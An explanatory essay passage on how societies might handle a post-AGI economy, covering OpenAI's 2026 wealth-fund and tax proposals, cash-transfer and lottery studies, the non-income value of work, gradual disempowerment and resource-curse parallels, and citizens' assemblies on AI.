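On April 6, 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper on how governments should respond to superintelligence. *OpenAI proposes robot taxes, wealth fund, four-day work week* describes the main proposal as a nationally managed public wealth fund that would give every American citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. AI companies would supply part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in a wide range of long-term assets, including AI firms. OpenAI also proposes shifting taxes from payrolls towards corporate income, capital gains and automated labour. The Decoder reports that the higher capital gains taxes would fall on top earners. OpenAI's accompanying announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

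These are broadly the measures that Korinek and Lockwood discuss, and some of them would cost OpenAI's shareholders money. But OpenAI has a large interest in the debate's outcome. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, collected policy specialists' reactions to OpenAI's paper. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI the most interested party in the conversation but agreed that governments had fallen behind. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had heard most of the ideas in Senate forums in 2023 and 2024 and said a real mechanism for achieving them was missing. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment was harsher, arguing that changes this large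 won't happen without a hard political fight and that the paper therefore amounts to "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

The company's political spending gives that charge some support. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores, the main author of New York's AI safety law. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI liked several of the paper's safety proposals and hoped that OpenAI would stop attacking politicians who push for the same things. Leicht suggested the fair test of whether the industry spends its lobbying money to support the wealth fund and the taxes.

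OpenAI has since awarded 14 grants for outside work, worth $1 million in total plus credits for using its models (*New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). The Tax Foundation will study how AI could change the balance between taxes on labour and on capital, and a European think tank will compare forms of shared ownership. They will report in 2027. The sum is tiny compared with the trillions a fund would need, but useful studies of tax design don't cost much.

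### What cash trials have found

People often object that a basic income would make recipients stop working. Alaska's dividend is good evidence because nearly everyone gets it and it has lasted for decades. In a 2022 study, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had resembled it before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with jobs, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. However, the dividend has usually been between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

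OpenResearch, a non-profit that Sam Altman helped to fund, tested a larger sum. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that the people who got $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to be working than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours less a week. Most of them kept working, and their incomes without the payments were about $1,500 a year lower than the comparison group's, a gap much smaller than the $12,000 a year they received. They spent more on basic needs and on helping relatives.

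Both results are useful to a government during the transition, when it still needs people to work and wants to know how a cash payment affects them. They are much less informative about an economy without wages, where a fall in hours worked would hardly matter because machines would be doing the work. The pressing question would be whether people can live on the payment alone, perhaps for life, and no participant in Texas had to do that with no prospect of a job. Participants also knew that the money would stop after three years, so quitting a job would have been rash.

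A trial of this size also can't test how payments affect prices. A thousand recipients scattered across two states can't push up rents, but if every tenant in a city gets the same payment and nobody builds more housing, landlords may end up with part of it through higher rents.

Alaska's dividend does cover everyone, but its main result depends on businesses needing paid workers. Jones and Marinescu suggest that employment held up because residents spent their dividends in local shops and restaurants, which then hired more people. In a post-AGI economy, those businesses could meet the extra demand with more machines.

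The trials also can't test whether the payments would keep political support. The money came from a charity in one case and from oil in the other, so taxpayers didn't have to keep agreeing to fund them. Growiec and colleagues note that no country has adopted a permanent basic income, which means there is no example of one lasting through a change of government or a deep recession.

### Countries that own no leading AI companies

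Most countries would be buying AI from abroad. Growiec and colleagues observe that it makes no difference to inequality within these countries whether the income from AI goes to foreign shareholders or to an AI system that acts for itself, because the money leaves the country either way.

A hypothetical example shows how this affects the budget. A country has 500,000 office clerks who earn $20,000 each. Together they earn $10 billion and pay 35% of it, or $3.5 billion, in taxes. Their employers replace them with foreign AI services that cost $4 billion.

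| | Revenue |
| --- | --- |
| Before: 35% tax on $10 billion of wages | $3.5 billion |
| After: 25% tax on the employers' extra profit of $6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| After: 20% levy on $4 billion of AI services | $0.8 billion |

The government has lost $1.2 billion a year and has 500,000 people to support. If the employers are foreign-owned too and move their profits abroad, it collects only the $0.8 billion. Bastani and colleagues get a similar result for the European Union. When foreigners supply the extra capital, budgets worsen even if governments hold public services at their present size, because they don't collect consumption tax on money paid abroad and may not collect capital tax on it either.

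Wossnig asks which taxes can still reach profits that companies hold abroad. A tax on domestic sales has the best chance, because companies can't move their customers to a tax haven. Growiec and colleagues describe a similar plan in which companies would contribute to a public fund in proportion to their sales in each country. Such charges are feasible in principle, but they invite retaliation. Canada scrapped its tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Countries that adopted such a tax together would be harder to pressure.

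Countries that depend less on taxing wages aren't necessarily safer. In Latin America and the Caribbean, taxes on goods and services raised 49.2% of revenue in 2024 and personal income tax only 9.6%, according to RegFollower. That mix resembles the tax system Korinek and Lockwood recommend. But taxes on spending raise money only when residents have money to spend, so this revenue would also fall if wages fell and the profits went to California.

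The other approach is to own part of the foreign companies. Norway has no leading AI laboratory, but its sovereign wealth fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including large holdings in American technology firms. A country with savings can do the same, and its pension funds may already have started. A country where the average income is $2,000 a year can't save $250,000 per adult, or even $2,500, without cutting spending on food and medicine now.

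Poorer countries would still benefit from using cheap AI. A rural clinic, for example, might get expert medical advice for almost nothing. But people who can no longer sell their work need money even for cheap goods, and OpenAI's proposed fund would pay only American citizens. No existing treaty obliges the countries that own AI companies to share the profits with anyone else. The Windfall Trust, one of OpenAI's grantees, plans a working group on international coordination.

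## Purpose and political influence without paid work

A dividend or a basic income could replace a wage, but many people also get their daily routine and most of their company from work. Workers as a group have some power over employers and governments because both depend on their labor. In a post-AGI economy, people could be well off and still lose the routine, the company and this power.

### What a job provides besides money

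The social psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that a job meets five needs apart from income. It structures the day, brings people into contact with others outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and keeps them active. Employers don't set out to provide these benefits and people take jobs for the money, so the benefits can disappear without anyone deciding to take them away.

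Her account grew out of research in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930, leaving most families without work. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes people who did less even though they had more free time. Library loans fell by about half, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Men dawdled in the street and struggled to say how they had spent the day. Many women had lost mill jobs too, but housework still filled their time. After long unemployment, people stopped using even the few opportunities they had left.

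The villagers were also poor. They lived on relief payments far below their old wages, and some had used those up. Hunger and worry can make people listless too, so Marienthal can't show whether a good income would have prevented the apathy.

### Equal money, with and without work

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, tested whether work improves wellbeing beyond the income it provides. They studied 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who may not legally take formal jobs there. They randomly offered some people paid work as surveyors, gave others the same weekly amount in cash, and gave a third group neither. Work raised people's psychological and social wellbeing substantially more than cash did. In an earlier version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone brought no improvement, although each week's payment was more than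 twice what recipients had in savings. Most of the benefit from working went to men. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay.

This is strong evidence that a job can matter for reasons other than income, but weaker evidence that only a job can provide those benefits. A refugee camp offers few other ways to spend the day, whereas a retired teacher in an ordinary town might have a choir, an allotment and grandchildren. The jobs were also temporary, so nobody knows whether the benefit would have lasted.

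In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than similar players, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller. The mental health questions covered anxiety, sleep and whether people felt important, according to *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, a summary from Lindqvist's research institute, SOFI.

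But most winners kept working. In an earlier study of Swedish lottery players, Cesarini, Lindqvist and co-authors found that yearly earnings fell by only about 1% of the prize, so someone who won $100,000 earned roughly $1,000 a year less. The lottery results therefore show how people respond to money on top of a job rather than instead of one. A generous income after AGI would probably relieve people's financial worries, but neither study gives much reason to think it would provide the other things on Jahoda's list.

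### Whether it matters that other people still work

Someone who loses a job in 2026 is out of work while most of their neighbours still have jobs. If unemployment harms people because of that contrast, the harm should fade once hardly anyone has a job, but if they suffer from the lack of work itself, it would spread to nearly everyone.

Unemployment seems to harm people partly because they lose what a job provides and partly because they are expected to have one. *The need for work*, a survey of 998 Germans, compared employees with unemployed people, students, homemakers and retirees. Employees, even unskilled manual workers, had more structure, contact, shared purpose and activity than people without jobs. But students, homemakers and retirees did not differ significantly from employees in status, presumably because nobody expects them to have a job.

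In a 2014 study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied with life when they retired, although their days hardly changed. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurt men less where more people around them were also unemployed.

The shame of being out of work would probably shrink in a post-AGI economy, but people would still have to find structure and company outside work. Getting a formal job helped people in the refugee camps even though hardly anyone there had one. Part of the benefit may have been merely positional, because the job raised workers above their neighbours.

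The transition could be harder in this respect than the economy that follows, because the first people displaced would lose their jobs while their friends still had theirs.

### The case for life without work

John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher, argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that people should welcome the end of paid work. He thinks most jobs are bad for the people who do them. Work takes up most of their waking lives, it is often insecure or unfairly paid, and no worker can change this alone because refusing a bad job means losing the income. In his view, people could develop skills and find company without paid jobs.

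Danaher admits that something would be lost if machines could cure diseases and prove theorems better than people can, because human effort would no longer matter much to the result. Part of his answer is games, which the philosopher Bernard Suits defined broadly as choosing to overcome obstacles one could avoid. Mountain climbing is a game in this sense, because a climber could reach the summit by helicopter but chooses to climb.

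In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a more extreme case, in which machines make even most hobbies pointless. Nobody would need to exercise, for example, if a pill kept people fit. He thinks pleasure and rich experience would remain valuable, and that some purposes would still need a particular person. If a grandmother wants her grandson to cook her dinner, a robot can't do it for him, even if it cooks better.

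Marienthal suggests that people don't automatically organise their free time, though it doesn't refute either philosopher, since its residents were poor and had not chosen to stop working. Unlike most hobbies, a job makes people turn up even when they don't feel like it. Life without work seems most likely to go well for people who belong to a group that expects them to turn up, such as a team with a match on Saturday.

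### What could be tried beforehand

A shorter working week is an obvious way to test how people fare with less paid work. Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues reported in 2025 on 141 organisations in six countries that cut working hours without cutting pay. Burnout fell and mental health improved compared with 12 organisations that had made no change. The employers had volunteered, so they may have been unusually well suited to shorter hours. Their staff also kept most of their working hours, so the results don't show how people would fare without paid work.

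People may need only a little paid work to benefit their mental health. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed about 70,000 British adults and found in 2019 that moving from unemployment into a job of eight hours a week or less improved mental health, while longer hours brought no clear further gain. If AI took over four-fifths of the work of 100 full-time clerks, rather than the fifth in the earlier example, the remaining work would still give each of them one day a week. One day's pay wouldn't cover the rent, so they would also need other income.

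In October 2020 the regional employment service began offering a job to every Marienthal resident who had been unemployed for more than a year. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomised who started first, and found gains in income and in several of the things Jahoda had listed, including structure, contact and shared purpose. It's unclear whether such jobs would help as much if everyone knew a machine could do them better. A trial could test this now by giving people tasks that AI already does well.

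### The argument that governments will stop needing people

Losing influence could be worse than losing purpose, because people without influence may be unable to protect their incomes either. Two works from 2025 set out the danger. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, concentrate on governments and companies that no longer gain anything by investing in people. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

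1. Governments serve ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
2. AGI could do the work, bring in the revenue and fill most posts in the army and the civil service.
3. Governments would then have much less reason to serve people.
4. Votes, laws and protests would not make up for this, because the same changes would weaken them too.
5. People would therefore gradually lose influence, and perhaps their living standards as well.

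The first premise has some historical support. States that needed educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Drago and Laine also cite research on ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with chariots and bronze weapons could dominate everyone else. Iron later let states arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated.

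The second premise requires capable robots as well as AGI as usually defined, since soldiers and police do physical work. It doesn't require every human job to disappear. Drago and Laine argue that even if parents always want human teachers, a government might have no reason to pay for schools if educated people no longer added to its revenue.

The fourth premise is the most disputed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, the state and culture can't be relied on to correct each other. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend the money lobbying for laws that let it replace more. Officials may come to rely on AI to draft and interpret laws that few citizens can follow. AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it begins.

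A fund or basic income that replaces lost wages can still weaken citizens' political influence. At present the government depends on its citizens for taxes. If it instead taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on the government, which could threaten to stop the payments.

### What happened in countries with oil

Governments that live on oil revenue already need their people less than most do, so they offer a partial test. Ross (2015) reviews the research in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and finds strong evidence that oil wealth helps dictatorships survive. Between 1960 and 1979, authoritarian countries with and without oil were equally likely to become democracies. After 1979, those without oil were almost three times as likely to become democracies as those with it.

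The date matters because many governments took over their oil industries in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies had collected much of the profit. So the effect seems to depend on who gets the money as well as on how much there is.

Ross describes an experiment that directly tested the link between tax and accountability among 1,863 villagers in Indonesia. Those in the taxation group monitored their officials more closely, but those in the group that considered a windfall did not.

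Some researchers doubt that oil is the cause. They point out that a country's level of democracy doesn't reliably change when its oil income rises or falls. Ross replies that a ruler may need years of high revenue to build a system of favours, so short-term changes in income would reveal little about oil's effect. The evidence that oil damages existing democracies is much weaker, and some studies find that it makes them more stable.

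That is encouraging for countries that are already democratic. Norway's people have benefited greatly from oil, and the country had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before discovering it. Drago and Laine accept the example but warn that few countries have institutions as good as Norway's.

Dictatorships also differ in how well their people live. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) compares Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

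Eibl and Hertog argue that Oman differed because its rulers faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow them, and responded by using public services to win people over. Across oil-rich countries, such threats were associated with secondary school enrolment about 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years. Omanis got clinics and schools this way, but they did not gain control of their government.

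Whether this would work after AGI depends on whether people could still threaten a government. Drago and Laine doubt they could, because AI could help rulers find opponents and autonomous weapons could defeat an uprising. They also expect rulers to withdraw benefits once the danger has passed. Eibl and Hertog expect the benefits to last because cutting them would give opponents a cause to organize around, but this also assumes that people could still organize against the government.

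The comparison with oil states could understate or overstate AGI's effect on people's political influence. Oil states still need people to run the ministries and the army, so AGI could weaken that influence further than oil has. But most of the worst-governed oil states had little democracy to lose, unlike many of the countries that will adopt AGI early.

### Votes, laws and ownership

The best objection to the argument is that people don't need a job to vote. Retired people do little paid work and rarely serve as soldiers, yet rich countries spend roughly 8% of their output on public pensions. Politicians who cut pensions risk losing the next election.

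Pensioners are an imperfect test of whether voting can protect people without paid work, though, because workers also defend pensions. Workers expect to draw a pension themselves, and without pensions they would have to support their parents. A post-AGI economy would have no large group of workers to take the pensioners' side. Voting would have to protect people by itself, and it may well do so where elections are secure.

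Law can also bind a government that has lost its other reasons to behave well, as long as someone enforces it. A president who wanted to cancel an election in 2026 would need thousands of officials, police and soldiers to cooperate, and many would refuse. If AI did their jobs and obeyed every order, the president would need only a few engineers. Countries could keep people in these posts, or require the AI systems that replace them to refuse illegal orders, which would take engineering as well as legislation.

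Wide ownership protects people in a different way, by making the government depend on them for revenue. If machines earn $1 trillion a year for a country and a state fund owns them, the government receives the trillion and decides how much to pass on. If citizens own the machines and pay a 30% tax, the government collects $300 billion from them. This is a reason to prefer personal stakes to a state fund, though the citizens' hold over the government would be weak if companies deducted the tax automatically.

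Ownership might not be enough either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocrats owned a great deal when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to the new industrialists. People who own shares in 2026's leading companies could find that other companies matter more in 2040.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises another objection, that the scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, when mass job losses might provoke voters to interrupt it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a country that held back could fall behind its rivals. They think preventing disempowerment will take international coordination, and admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan.

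The argument shows that people's political influence rests partly on being needed, and that they should not count on always being needed. They would not necessarily lose that influence, since oil wealth has not usually destroyed established democracies.

### Using bargaining power while it exists

Workers can win limits on AI while employers still need them. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days and won a contract under which studios can't credit AI as a writer or force writers to use it. The strike would have achieved little if studios could already have made good films without the writers.

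Citizens will likewise find it easier to win rights to an income, a share in ownership and limits on automated policing while a general strike would still close the hospitals and ports. Putting the most important rights in a constitution makes them harder to repeal, although Alaska's experience shows that the wording has to protect the payments as well as the fund. No household can win such rights alone, so this preparation depends on unions, political parties and campaigns.

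People would also need to notice that they were losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, what share of the economy it controls and how complicated laws have become. Drago and Laine would watch where governments get their money. Saudi Arabia, for example, got about 75% of its revenue from oil. If taxes on AI companies approached that share of another government's revenue, that government would need everyone else much less.

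Kulveit and colleagues regard legal limits on AI's role mostly as stopgaps, because companies and governments would have strong incentives to get around them. They also want faster and more representative ways for people to make decisions. Drago and Laine similarly propose strengthening democratic institutions, along with building AI that makes people more productive instead of replacing them.

### What citizens' assemblies have recommended

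A citizens' assembly brings together ordinary people, usually chosen partly by lot, to hear evidence and agree on proposals. Unlike people answering a poll, its members have time to study a question.

EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an assembly held in French-speaking Switzerland over four days in November 2025. Its 40 members agreed on 20 proposals, including a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses. They wanted to adapt unemployment insurance to AI, and asked unions and other national organisations to put money into retraining. They also called for a federal AI office and for more funding for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together. In effect, they asked the state to support some of what jobs now provide, though they did not use Jahoda's terms.

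Officials would struggle to prove which job losses the levy should cover, but the proposals show that people with no special expertise can turn general worry into specific policies in four days.

The assembly was less representative than a random draw suggests. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people, of whom 734 answered a survey and 177 offered to attend. They chose the 40 members to balance age, sex, education and politics, which corrected some of the bias among the volunteers. But very few members were unemployed and most had enough money, so the assembly discussed job loss largely without the people who knew most about it.

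The organiser, EPFL, also had an interest in the result. The university develops AI, one of its professors gave the main introduction, and one proposal called for lasting research funding and named EPFL as an example. Members rated the organisers as very neutral. They also viewed AI more favourably at the end than at the start, which could reflect better information, the choice of speakers or both.

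Ireland has tried the method on a narrower subject, AI in healthcare. A jury of 24 people met between September and December 2024 and called for strong legislation and regulation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens' assembly on AI policy and ethics* reports that a parliamentary committee then included a national citizens' assembly on AI among the 85 recommendations of its first interim report. The committee repeated the call in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

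These assemblies could only advise. Governments can ignore their advice, so an assembly gives the public a real say only if something obliges politicians to respond. Ireland's assembly on abortion had more effect because a referendum followed in 2018, and voters changed the constitution. Swiss citizens can force a referendum themselves. If supporters of the levy on AI providers collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months, there must be a national vote on putting it in the constitution.
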